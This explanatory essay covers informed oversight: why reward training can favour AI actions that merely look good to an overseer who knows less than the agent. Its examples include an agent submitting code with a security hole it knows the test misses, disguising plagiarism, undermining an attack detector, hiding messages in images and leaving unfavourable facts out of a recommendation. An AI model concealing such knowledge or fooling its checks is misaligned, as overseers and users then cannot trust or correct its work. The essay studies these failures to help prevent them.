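# Informed Oversight and Inaccessible Information: Judging an AI That Knows More Than Its Overseer

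## Training an AI by judging what it does

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them towards whatever scores well. A judge can only reward what the judge recognises as good, but an AI system may know something about its work that the judge does not, for instance that its change to a program creates a security hole. Training then favours work that looks good to the judge, even when it is not. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this problem informed oversight in 2016. In 2020 he extended it to inaccessible information, meaning knowledge that a model may pick up and use but that no known training method would make it report.

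The agent is the AI system in training, and the overseer is the person or system whose evaluation of an action becomes the agent's reward. An action can be almost any output of the agent, such as a move in a game, a paragraph, a piece of code, or an instruction to a firewall. Oversight is informed when the overseer can find out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is.

### Training by reward

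A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces an action, the overseer scores it, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats many times. No one writes out rules for good behaviour, and the scores are the algorithm's only source of information about what the overseer wants.

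Training therefore changes the weights in the same way whether a score is correct or mistaken. Suppose a rater gives seven points out of ten to a hesitant answer that is right and nine to a confident answer that is wrong. Training will make confident wrong answers more common. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because training favors weights that produce higher-scoring answers.

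*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal, its general term for labels, rewards and anything else a system learns from. For some tasks, a short program can supply the signal, for example by counting the score in a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the signal by demonstrating the task (labelling an image, steering a robot) or by judging attempts at it. Developers of chat assistants rely heavily on judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those comparisons, and the second model then scores far more outputs than any team of raters could. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all trained models with this method or close variants of it.

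### Where human scores run out

There are also tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge. Christiano and colleagues call them "beyond human scale" and give as examples setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of what the agent observes to say whether it is doing well.

Developers can sometimes wait to see whether an AI's decision was good, but this is slow. If the AI had to choose between two designs for a city's transit system, they could see which kind of system thrives, but each new data point would take about ten years. In practice, they tend to use a proxy, a quick measurement that correlates with what they want. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, users' reported satisfaction may be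 a fair guide to whether a service benefits them, but an agent that maximises it may do so by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) classes two familiar faults of language models as examples of the same problem: misleading information, and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

People begin to struggle with judgements well below the scale of a national economy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions of the sort AI overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a factual claim is true. The plurality answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet, a current AI model. Shi and colleagues describe the human at the end of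 the oversight chain as "fast becoming the weak link".

The near-tie is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only question sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and their raters came from an online pool, not from the relevant professions, so the figures don't estimate how often people misjudge ordinary AI output. Still, a committee that gets more than a third of difficult safety questions wrong would be a poor source of reward for those questions. Developers also couldn't just use the model's judgement instead, because the committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, which shows that human judgement still carried information the model lacked.

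### Iterated amplification

If a person can't judge an AI's work well enough, the kind of system being trained might help them. Christiano proposed this approach, called iterated amplification, as a way to build up a training signal for tasks that no human can judge alone. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), it assumes that a person who cannot do a large task can still break a piece of it into clear smaller parts, and that the person can do very small instances of the task unaided.

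For example, a person defending a company's network cannot follow everything that happens on it, but can usually say whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. Suppose that earlier rounds have produced a model, X, that gives decent answers about attacks on one type of machine. The next round might go like this.

1. The human receives a question too big to answer alone: how should the company defend this collection of servers and routers?
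2. The human splits it into three: what attacks threaten the servers, what attacks threaten the routers, and how might the two interact?
3. Copies of X answer the three subquestions. They can work one after another, so that a later copy makes use of an earlier copy's answer.
4. The human reads the subanswers, decides how much weight each deserves, and settles on an overall answer.
5. Developers collect many such questions with their final answers and train X to go straight from question to answer, with no human and no subquestions in between.
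6. The improved X takes the place of the old one, and the human can now hand its copies larger pieces of work.

Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the composite in steps 1 to 4, the human H working with several copies of X. Step 5 is commonly called distillation, which means training one fast model to reproduce, or to earn the approval of, a slower and more capable overseer. At first X answers at random, so the composite is no better than the human alone, and X learns to answer only the small questions that a person can answer without help. With X's help on those, the human can answer slightly larger questions, which X then learns to answer, and the process repeats. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues also train a separate model to imitate the human's part, choosing subquestions and combining subanswers, and use it in place of the human to generate most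 of the training data.

One of their toy tasks shows the mechanism with nothing else in the way. Let $\sigma$ be a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards, and ask where the card in position $x$ ends up after many shuffles. The useful fact is that

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)).$$

A model that can answer for $k$ shuffles can therefore answer for $2k$ if someone asks it twice, feeding the first answer into the second question. Distillation turns the two calls into one, so the next round starts from $2k$ and reaches $4k$. Errors also compound, because the combined answer is right only when both subanswers are right.

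On this task and four others like it, the models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. This is only slightly encouraging, because a hand-written program played the part of the human and the tasks were built to split cleanly into parts. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

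### The hope that the overseer stays ahead

The scheme is attractive for safety because the overseer should always be somewhat more capable than the agent it trains, since the copies that help the human improve as the agent does. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the group still provides a useful training signal. They are encouraged that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a single model would not have.

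Everything here assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone, but results from Shi and colleagues suggest that this should not be taken for granted. They gave raters two kinds of AI help. The first showed three candidate answers with short reasons. The second broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers the model was confident of, leaving the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second, but the raters' answers moved towards the model's. Committee accuracy rose on questions that the model, working alone, got right. On questions it got wrong, committee accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% with the first kind of help and 22% with the second, so raters with help caught fewer of the model's errors.

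The study did not test iterated amplification, because the model split the work into subtasks, a job amplification leaves to the human. In one of the eight question sets, the model had also already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues also caution that they compared conditions without identifying causes. But the study is evidence against the idea that a person plus a model is automatically a better judge than the model alone.

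A subtler difficulty is that distillation discards the step-by-step breakdown that the human used, and X may reach its answers by another route, with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. This is true whether X learns by imitating the composite's answers, as in the toy experiments, or by maximising a reward function learned from the composite, as Christiano and colleagues suspected would happen in many important applications. The second method is again training by reward, but with a stronger judge.

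Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined how this affects the overseer's lead in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He considered a version of iterated amplification in which the amplified system also inspects the model for deceptive or dangerous behaviour whenever the training target changes. That overseer is at least as strong as every target the model has learned to imitate. But the model could become stronger than its targets if it finds a much more compact way of doing what they do, and Hubinger thought the method would be impractical without such compression. Iterated amplification therefore aims to keep the overseer ahead of the model but doesn't guarantee it, so developers would have to check whether the overseer is still ahead.

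### Seeing, understanding and being more capable

Even if the overseer is more capable than the agent, as hoped, whether it can judge the agent's actions depends on how three easily confused abilities relate to one another.

The simplest is to observe what the agent observed. If the agent based its action on a log file, a document or a camera image, the overseer can have it too. Engineers can often arrange this by copying the agent's inputs, although in iterated amplification it may take many participants to look at them all. A human in that scheme might see only a few lines of a hundred-page design document and rely on copies of the model for the rest.

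An overseer can see what an agent does without understanding what the agent understood. A stream of bits crossing a network interface means almost nothing to someone who merely sees it, but an agent with long training on network traffic may recognise the start of an attack. Training built that ability into the agent's weights through an enormous number of small adjustments, and the agent may never have put the thought into words that anyone could read. An overseer who thinks the stream is harmless will give a high score to an agent that lets the attack through.

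Being more capable in general means reasoning more carefully, knowing more, and solving harder problems across a wide range of tasks. Suppose a head of security is a better analyst than a junior colleague, but the junior has spent six months watching one company's traffic and knows that a certain server never sends anything at night. If the junior proposes ignoring a burst of traffic from that server at three in the morning, the head may see the same record and still approve the bad decision, because the head doesn't know that the server normally sends nothing at that hour.

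The head of security could ask, or could study six months of records. The case for optimism about AI overseers is roughly the same. An overseer that is more capable than the agent and can consult copies of the model ought to be able to work out whatever the agent worked out. But an agent's knowledge comes from fitting its weights to a vast number of examples, and an overseer that reasons explicitly through subquestions may not recover all of it, even with access to those examples. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, says that overseeing an agent can be difficult even for an overseer smarter than the agent.

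It is unclear whether an overseer that is more capable than an agent will always understand what the agent understands about its own actions. If so, developers can solve informed oversight by keeping the overseer more capable than the agent. Otherwise, they also need a way to get the agent's knowledge to the overseer.

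## Why a smarter overseer can still misjudge an action

In March 2016 Christiano described the problem as a game between an agent and an overseer who wants what the developers want and is more powerful and better informed than the agent. Even so, he thought it unclear whether rewarding the agent based on the overseer's judgement would get the agent to do its best.

### The oversight game

An agent A receives an input $x$, produces an output $y$, and gets the overseer B's score $B(x, y)$ as its reward. The actual quality of the output is $U(x, y)$. B cannot observe $U$ directly, so its score is an estimate. The goal is for A to maximise $U$ as well as it can.

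The last phrase makes the goal fairly modest. A weak agent may write weak code, and no reward will quickly change that. But if A has some inkling that one output is better than another, developers want A to use it when choosing. They want A to pick the $y$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}_A[U(x, y)]$, the expected value of $U$ given everything A knows. Training by reward pushes A towards the $y$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}_A[B(x, y)]$, so the question is when the two rules give the same output.

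Arbital gives a sufficient condition, that B's score be an efficient estimate of $U$ relative to A. Roughly, this means that A, using all it knows, cannot predict whether the score will be too high or too low. B may make large errors as long as A can't predict their direction, because then A has nothing to exploit and can do no better than aim at $U$.

### When the overseer sees everything the agent sees

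A month earlier, Christiano had worked out a case where this condition holds. Suppose A and B are perfect Bayesians. Each starts with a probability for every way the world might be, called its prior, and updates those probabilities correctly on whatever it observes. Suppose also that B's evidence is strictly finer than A's, meaning that B observes everything A observes and more.

Let $E^1$ be A's evidence, $E^0$ be B's evidence, and $f(a)$ be the true worth of an action $a$, which is $U$ with the input held fixed. A superscript on a probability $\mathbb{P}$ or an expected value $\mathbb{E}$ shows whose beliefs are used, 0 for the overseer's and 1 for the agent's.

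B scores an action at $\mathbb{E}^0[f(a) \mid E^0]$, its best estimate given what it has seen. A has to act before it knows what B will see. It therefore weighs each possible $E^0$ by how likely it thinks it, and picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_{E^0} \mathbb{E}^0[f(a) \mid E^0]\;\mathbb{P}^1(E^0 \mid E^1).$$

If A and B share a prior, we can drop the superscripts on $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{E}$. The sum is then the average of B's estimates over everything B might see, given what A saw. Because $E^0$ contains $E^1$, the law of total expectation makes that average equal to $\mathbb{E}[f(a) \mid E^1]$, which is A's estimate of the action's value. An agent that cares only about reward therefore makes the same choices as an agent that cares about $f$.

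For example, suppose A is changing a program and can submit a fast version or a slow one. The slow version is worth 7 whatever happens. The fast version is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it contains a security hole. Both systems can read the code, and B can also run an automatic test once A has submitted. They hold the same beliefs about the fast version:

| Fast version | Test gives a warning | Test comes back clean |
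|---|---|---|
| Has a hole | 8% | 2% |
| Has no hole | 12% | 78% |

After a warning, the chance of a hole is 8 in 20, so B scores the fast version at $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 30 = -6$. After a clean result, the chance is 2 in 80 and the score is $0.975 \times 10 - 0.025 \times 30 = 9$. A doesn't know which result will come, but it expects a warning 20% of the time, so its expected reward for the fast version is $0.2 \times (-6) + 0.8 \times 9 = 6$. A can also estimate the version's worth directly from the 10% overall chance of a hole, which gives $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 30 = 6$. The slow version earns 7, so A submits it, which is the right choice given what A knows.

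When the priors differ, A behaves as if it held what Christiano called a hybrid prior, which uses A's probabilities for what B will observe and B's probabilities for everything else given that observation. Suppose A thinks the test gives a warning only 5% of the time. A's expected reward for the fast version then rises to 8.25, so A submits it, although its expected value is 6 under B's beliefs. Repeated training should correct this kind of mistake, because A learns how often warnings occur.

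A disagreement about what a clean result means, by contrast, does not affect A's choice. A may believe that clean results hide holes far more often than B thinks, but the reward after a clean result is 9 either way. Developers would want this if B is right, but if A is right, its better judgement goes unused.

### One fact the overseer lacks

Now suppose A studies its fast version more closely and learns that it contains a hole the test will miss. This is the 2% cell of the table. B still sees the code and a clean test, so it gives the fast version 9. The slow, safe version that A had been submitting earns 7, so A switches to the fast one, and the developers get a program worth −30. If B had also known about the hole, it would have scored the fast version at −30, and A would have stayed with the slow one.

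The derivation fails at one step, because A's reward depends on $\mathbb{E}[f(a) \mid E^0]$, while A's own estimate of the action's worth averages over $\mathbb{E}[f(a) \mid E^0, E^1]$. The two are equal when B's evidence contains A's, but otherwise they can be, for example, 9 and −30.

B's reasoning is sound. Only one in forty fast versions with clean tests has a hole, and 9 is the right average score over the forty. But A can tell which version has the hole, and the reward gives A no reason to withhold it.

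The figure of one in forty also stops being true once A can act on what it knows. Suppose skipping a security check makes a program slightly faster and the test doesn't detect the omission, so B scores the program a point higher. Training will push A towards skipping the check every time, and soon most of the fast versions with clean tests will have security holes. If B realises this, it can mark all of them down, but then A earns nothing extra for a fast version that is safe.

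*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that do safety research. It argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also predicts that the mistakes will look unlike human ones, which would make reviewers' experience with colleagues' errors less useful.

### Knowledge that comes from computing

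Letting B see whatever A sees would not have helped in the example, because both were already reading the same code, and A found the hole by thinking about what it read.

The Bayesian argument can't account for this, because a perfect Bayesian already knows every consequence of what it has observed. A real system has to learn logical facts, such as a clever argument or a match between two texts, by working them out rather than by observing anything new. Two systems can hold identical evidence and know different things, depending on which consequences each has worked out.

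An overseer that computes more than the agent will usually know more logical facts, but it may not know all the facts the agent knows. Suppose both read a 300-clause contract in which a few pairs of clauses clash. The agent compares 500 of the 44,850 pairs at random, and the overseer compares 5,000. The overseer now understands the contract better by any ordinary standard. Yet if the agent has found a clash, there is only about an 11% chance that the overseer compared the same two clauses. If the clash appears only when someone reads three clauses together, there are about 4.5 million combinations, and 5,000 comparisons cover about 0.1% of them.

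A good overseer, like a good lawyer, wouldn't compare clauses at random, so its real chances should be better than these. But the Bayesian argument requires an overseer that knows everything the agent knows about the action, and an overseer that knows more overall can still lack much of that knowledge.

The problem is worse because the agent chooses the action. If the overseer and the agent both studied a contract picked at random, the stronger system would normally know more about it. But an agent often discovers something first and then builds its action on it. Suppose an agent drafting a contract notices that one well-worded clause cancels another forty pages later. If the clause makes the draft read better, the reward favours keeping it, and the overseer must rediscover the conflict. An overseer can therefore know more than the agent about contracts in general but less about most of the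 contracts the agent submits.

Arbital also attributes the difficulty to thoughts that A has while selecting $y$ and that B never has. B could inspect A's thinking along with its output, but Arbital cautions that B would then need to understand how A is built internally, and it favors a solution that assumes much less about A.

### Plagiarism

In Christiano's example, the overseer wants an original picture, and the agent copies an existing picture with some changes. The overseer can judge how good the picture looks by looking at it, but not whether it is original, because originality depends on how the picture was made and on every other picture in the world. Christiano noted that the agent has to look at only one existing picture to make a derivative work, whereas an overseer checking whether a work is derivative has to consider all of them.

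The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, added the problem to its research agenda the same year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) changed the example from pictures to novels. A system trained on human novels might be much less intelligent than a person and still submit a book that the person doesn't recognise as plagiarised. It could use a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search but would be obvious to anyone who compared the two books.

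Suppose there are a million published books, and the agent can either write an original story of quality 6 or disguise a copied one and reach quality 8. The overseer judges quality perfectly and rewards each story accordingly, but gives 0 to any story it knows is copied. With full information, it would give the original 6 and the copy 0. But it doesn't know which book to suspect, so it compares each story with 1,000 books chosen at random. It catches one copy in a thousand, so the agent's expected reward for copying is 7.992. For the original to earn more, the overseer would have to catch more than a quarter of copies, which means comparing every story with more than 250,000 books, while the agent only needs to know the one it copied.

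An overseer that is slightly smarter than the agent, or even one that reads a thousand times as much, ends up rewarding disguised borrowing. An overseer that had learned from the same million books as the agent might do better, if it recognised the source from memory.

The overseer lacks only about 20 bits of information, enough to identify one book out of a million, and a single comparison would settle the question once it had the title. Christiano pointed out that if the agent consults an external memory while it works, the overseer can check which works it looked at. If the agent has instead memorised the source in its weights, there is no such record, and he thought new techniques would be needed.

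Christiano had asked how the overseer could know enough. Taylor and colleagues also asked how to train systems that, besides acting well, "take actions that can be accurately assessed by overseers". This makes the agent partly responsible for being easy to assess, so it should prefer a story whose origins an overseer can trace to an equally good story whose origins the overseer can't. They saw the problem as close to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when human feedback is expensive. But they held that informed oversight stays hard even when feedback is cheap, because the system is complex and may be deceptive.

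They argued that a method should count as unsatisfactory in the long run if it relies on the system never discovering a certain fact or strategy. Even if today's agents don't disguise their borrowing, that is not enough, because a more capable agent is better able to find a way to do so. They also acknowledged that researchers did not yet know what kind of formal or statistical guarantee would justify trusting an assessment of such a system.

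*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders's reply to Christiano, proposes a scheme for discouraging a class of forbidden actions, even when the overseer can hardly recognise one from the action alone. The scheme assumes that developers can describe a set of possible pieces of advice that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, as the title of the copied book would, and that the agent correctly models the altered reward. Saunders added that a more general version would need a way to estimate the probability of detection.

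The probability of catching a copied story can be tiny. If the overseer compared each story with one book drawn at random from the million, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed two million points to outweigh the two points the agent gains by copying. An agent in training would almost never receive that penalty, so it would have to work out from its understanding of the set-up that copying lowers its expected reward. This is why the assumption about modelling the reward matters so much.

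### Wei Dai's objection

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano closely about these proposals, said he had never really understood the motivation for the problem. He couldn't see why it mattered whether an AI can create original art, and asked for an example with higher stakes.

The complaint is fair, since few people would give the problem much thought if the worst outcome were a glut of derivative novels. Christiano answered with a case from security. Someone wants an AI to protect them from attack and rewards it when no attack appears to have happened. The AI searches for actions that will lead the person to conclude that nothing happened, and one such action is to undermine whatever would have detected the attack. The same can happen to someone who wants money or resources, because an AI can convince them that they own a lot when they own very little.

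Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it can't follow. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to find, and that such actions may be an important part of how people act intelligently. An overseer that rejects them all loses much of what the agent has learned. Making the overseer stronger may not help, because by the time it understands those actions, the agent will have found more sophisticated ones. The rule is also unclear in practice, since any action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't.

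The overseer could relax the rule and accept an action because similar actions have turned out well before. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too useful to leave out, but it brings back the original problem, since the agent may know why this action is different from the earlier ones.

Dai next suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself. It would sometimes approve of a bad action, but it would make the same mistakes if it were deciding for itself. Christiano disagreed. An overseer that reaches a sophisticated decision by its own reasoning normally understands why the decision should work. An action found by a powerful search for high scores may look just as good without any such understanding behind it. In the earlier example, one in forty might be the right estimate for fast versions that B wrote itself, but far too low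 for versions that A selected.

Dai said he understood the problem a little better but still found it much less crisp than others in the field, partly because it lacked a clear motivating example. He also pointed out that a person can make the same mistake alone. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several ways of protecting a network, happen on one that merely fools the detector, and keep using it because it seems to work. Dai was right that this can happen, but reinforcement learning is much more likely to find methods that fool the detector. It tries an enormous number of them and reinforces whatever scores well, while a person working by trial and error tries only a handful.

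## Outputs that are easy to produce and hard to check

An agent that disguises a copied book knows the book's title, which is all the overseer needs to detect the copying. Developers might therefore give the agent an incentive to reveal what it knows. Whether this works depends on whether the information would raise or lower the agent's reward. Arbital gives four examples of outputs that are easy to produce and hard to check. According to an unsigned comment under the entry, the agent can prove that a good output is good in two of them, while in the other two it can only prove that a bad output is bad, which an agent with a bad output has no reason to do.

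### Proofs that an output is good

Suppose an overseer asks an agent for part of a solution to a Sudoku puzzle. The puzzle is enormous and has many solutions, because a computer could quickly check the answer on a newspaper-sized grid. The agent solves the puzzle and submits a few squares, which are good if they belong to some complete solution. The overseer is smarter than the agent and can find solutions of its own, but most of them will conflict with the agent's squares even if those squares are good. If the agent also submits its completed grid, the overseer only has to check that the grid obeys the rules and contains those squares.

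Another of Arbital's examples uses a one-way function, which is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse by finding an input that produces a given output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptographers have found no practical way to reverse SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting files. Let $O$ be such a function, and let a string $y$ be good if it equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, where $111x$ is an input that starts with three ones. The agent picks an $x$ and computes $y$ in one step. An overseer that sees only $y$ can't tell whether such an $x$ exists, but if the agent supplies $x$, the overseer can compute $O(111x)$ and compare.

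In both cases, the overseer can refuse to reward an output that comes without a proof. An agent with a good output can earn the reward by showing its proof, so the overseer can treat a missing proof as a bad sign. This works only if the agent has a proof the overseer can follow. An agent that fills in the right squares by trained intuition may have no completed grid to show.

Most work is harder to check than a completed Sudoku grid, but developers can train models to make their answers easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that convince a second model, the verifier, while a "sneaky" prover tries to get wrong solutions accepted. Both provers come from the same family of models, because the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that developers ask for answers. Developers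 would have to test the verifier again before relying on it with a more capable family.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the prover's job between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. The paper argues against defining a checkable model as one that is always correct, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give sound, checkable proofs on others.

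A proof may contain something its owner wants to keep private. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the proof is that row's label. With $m = 40$, an overseer who has the label can check the claim by reading 40 entries, but one without it may have to search about a trillion rows. The paper compares the rows to candidate drug molecules and the columns to laboratory tests. A company may want to prove that it has a molecule that passes every test without revealing the molecule.

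They prove that no protocol can do this for the table. Any protocol that reliably convinces the checker also gives it a substantial chance of learning a valid label, even if the checker can spend a long time on the task. They avoid the problem by having whoever supplies the test results, such as a laboratory, digitally sign each one. A checker that trusts the supplier can then rely on the signed results without repeating the tests.

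### Proofs that an output is bad

Arbital also describes an overseer who wants pictures of cats with no messages hidden in them. An agent that hid a message could prove it by revealing the message, but no short argument shows that a picture contains no hidden message of any kind. The overseer therefore has to give the same score to pictures with and without hidden messages. A high score rewards hidden messages, and a low score fails to reward pictures without them.

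The matching example with a one-way function reverses the earlier rule, so a string is good if it does *not* equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. The developers intend the agent to pick a string at random. If strings are 256 bits long and "short" means at most 100 bits, fewer than $2^{101}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings are bad, so a random string is almost certainly good. But an agent could instead pick a short $x$ and output $O(111x)$, which is bad but looks equally random. If the overseer asks for $x$, this agent can claim to know of none, just as an honest agent would.

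Computer scientists put a question in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. Whether the Sudoku squares are good is an NP question, and whether the random-looking string is good is a co-NP question. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, which would mean there is no general way to turn proofs that something is bad into proofs that something else is good. The common intuition that checking is easier than doing comes largely from NP problems, such as solving equations or guessing passwords.

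Arbital mentions one possible remedy: reward the agent for choosing its string in a provably random way, for instance by using random bits that the overseer supplies. This doesn't extend well to other tasks, such as drawing a cat, because the picture has to look like a cat and the developers want the agent to make better choices than chance would.

### Christiano's oracle model

Christiano's toy model makes it possible to count what each side has to spend. An oracle $O$ is a black box that takes a string and returns another, and nobody can learn anything about it except by submitting strings. Each submission is a query. The agent receives a string $x$ and must return a string $y$ that is ten times as long, with

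$$U(x, y) = 1 \quad \text{if } |y| = 10|x| \text{ and } O(y) \text{ begins with } x,$$

except that $y$ doesn't count if it equals $O(zxx)$ for some string $z$. Here $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in bits, and $zxx$ is $z$ followed by two copies of $x$.

Suppose $x$ has 20 bits, so $y$ has 200. The intended method is to try random values of $y$ until $O(y)$ begins with $x$. Each try succeeds with probability 1 in $2^{20}$, so the search takes about a million queries.

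The agent can cheat with one oracle query. It picks any 160-bit $z$, so that $zxx$ has 200 bits, and submits $O(zxx)$ as its answer. For this to work, the oracle must have a planted shortcut that makes $O(O(zxx))$ begin with $x$ for every $z$. Its outputs are otherwise random.

The overseer needs only one query to confirm that $O(y)$ begins with $x$. But to rule out the cheat, it would have to try all $2^{160}$ (about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$) values of $z$. Even with $10^{30}$ queries, it would cover less than a billionth of a billionth of them. It therefore gives both methods the full score, so an agent with a limited number of queries has a strong incentive to cheat.

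The agent can't prove its honesty with a log of failed attempts, because a cheater could list a million random strings, nearly all of which would fail the overseer's test, and put its own answer at the end. The only short proof available is $z$, which is evidence against the agent.

Saunders applied his scheme of rare checks and large penalties to this model. The overseer draws one $z$ at random and tests whether $O(zxx)$ equals $y$. The penalty for a match would have to exceed $2^{160}$, and training would almost never apply it, a problem that is far worse here than with copied books.

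Saunders also found that the scheme has side effects when the agent isn't sure whether its action is forbidden. For example, an agent choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post might be unsure whether its essay would resemble a book it hasn't read. There are far more books on Shakespeare, so it would write about the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay were more valuable. The scheme also favours actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to detect.

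*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes rewarding the agent with the overseer's score plus a bonus for the entropy of its outputs, a measure in bits of how unpredictable they are. The bonus is meant to make the agent spread its choices over all the high-scoring outputs rather than settle on one that happens to be bad. In the oracle model, about $2^{180}$ values of $y$ are good and at most $2^{160}$ are cheats, so an agent that spread its choices evenly over them would cheat at most about once in a million times.

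Christiano doubted that an agent with limited computing power would get that far, and suggested that it might just output $O(zxx)$ for a random $z$. This earns the full score and about 160 of the 180 available bits of entropy with a single query. He also thought the entropy would be hard to measure. A second model that estimates how often the agent produces each output can't distinguish cheats from good answers, so it can't deny the bonus only to cheats. The proposer suggested computing the entropy from the agent's own internal steps, but agreed that this would not work in the one-way function example.

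Even perfect optimisation helps only if bad outputs are rare, and Christiano thought they might often be common. Suppose a good plan has ten steps, each with two acceptable ways to carry it out, so there are 1,024 good plans. If a subtle mistake in the first step allows each of the other nine to be carried out in four ways, there are 262,144 plans with that mistake. An agent rewarded for variety would choose a flawed plan more than 99% of the time.

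### Arguments on both sides

Outputs are often easy to check in some respects and hard to check in others. If an agent submits a faster version of a program, the overseer can measure its speed by running it. Security is harder to check, because one successful attack proves that the program has a hole, but it may still have one after any number of attacks fail. It is therefore more accurate to classify each claim about an output as easy or hard to check than to classify the output as a whole.

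Developers can sometimes change the task so that good outputs are easy to recognise. For example, many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code for web pages, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format that cannot express anything harmful. An overseer could similarly reject programs that are too complicated to check and ask for simpler ones. But, as Christiano told Dai, the agent may have learned useful things that only the complicated programs can express.

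Another approach is to write out a very long proof and check part of it. Showing that no two clauses of a 300-clause contract clash takes 44,850 judgements, one for each pair. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied when a single untrusted AI can convince a checker of a result that depends on many human judgements, if the checker consults people only a few times. They gave protocols for robust results, which would not change if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong.

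For example, suppose a result would still hold if 1% of the judgements were wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, a random sample of 500 will include at least one error over 99% of the time. But a single clash can ruin a contract, and if only one of the 44,850 judgements is wrong, the same sample has about a 1% chance of including it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation that depends on outside judgements. With the signed answers that Chiesa and colleagues propose, the checker would not have to ask again, but someone would still have to judge each pair once.

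Many decisions can't be settled by proof. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to choose an equipment supplier. The agent knows that one supplier is cheap and delivers on time, but also that its main factory recently failed an inspection. Neither fact settles the matter, so a careful overseer would weigh both. An agent rewarded according to the overseer's opinion of its choice will mention the price and leave out the inspection. The comment on the Arbital entry says that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, and asks how to elicit the negative ones.

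Overseers have some reason for optimism, because people usually find it much easier to understand a flaw than to discover it. A reviewer who might search a program for weeks without finding a security hole can often confirm one in minutes once somebody points it out. Delegation can also be useful even if overseers miss some flaws, just as audits are useful even though they miss some fraud. But being able to confirm a flaw quickly only helps if somebody points it out. When nobody does, the overseer can't tell whether there was nothing to point out or the agent withheld it.

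Relying on the agent's own account has worked poorly in experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies in which a judge hears either one adviser or two advisers who argue for opposite answers. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two when researchers assigned the single adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the version with human advisers, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The advisers were told to defend an answer, so the studies don't show how often an AI would do this unprompted, but rewarding an AI for approval encourages the same behavior.

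According to the Arbital comment, an agent that chooses an action and is also rewarded for informative arguments about it, including arguments against it, will choose actions that give it a lot to reveal. Suppose one supplier is worth 7 points and has nothing to disclose, while another is worth 5 points and has a scandal that the agent gets 3 points for revealing. The agent will pick the second supplier, for a total of 8 points, and report the scandal honestly. Developers could avoid this by giving the reward for arguments to a separate critic, a model trained to find flaws in the agent's work.

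The overseer would also have to tell good objections from bad ones. Saunders considered a general version of his scheme that forbids any action if some possible explanation would show it to be worse than it first appears. But if the explanation can be any string of text, some strings may persuade the overseer to forbid safe actions. A method that collects every objection to an action will therefore reject good actions too, unless the overseer is hard to mislead.

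Even a method that revealed every objection the agent knows would miss some harms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that informed oversight doesn't address harmful side effects the AI didn't know about.

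## Side effects and delayed consequences the evaluator does not see

When an agent submits a story or a contract, the overseer at least has the whole text. Many other actions change something elsewhere, such as a server or a bank account, and the overseer has to infer the change from the evidence it receives. The agent that guards a computer system in Christiano's security example takes actions of this kind.

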